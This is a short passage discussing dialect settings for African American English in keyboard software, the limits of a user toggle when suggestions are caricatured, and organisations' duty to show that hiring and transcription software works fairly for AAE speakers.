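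Many Black respondents wanted to be able to switch between dialects. This option would settle some of these questions, because people who disagree about whether a keyboard should suggest AAE could each choose what they prefer, and the company would not have to guess anyone's race or dialect.

The company still has to choose the default, which matters because many people never change their settings. A switch also doesn't improve the quality of the keyboard's AAE. Someone who turns AAE on and gets a caricature must either put up with the stereotype or turn it off and have their dialect ignored. They would be right to give the keyboard a low score for respect even if its score for control were perfect.

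A speaker of African American English (AAE) can change the settings of their own keyboard, but not those of the program an employer uses to rank job applications or the speech recogniser that transcribes a police interview. The organisation using the software controls those settings, so it should have to show that the software works fairly for people who write and speak AAE.
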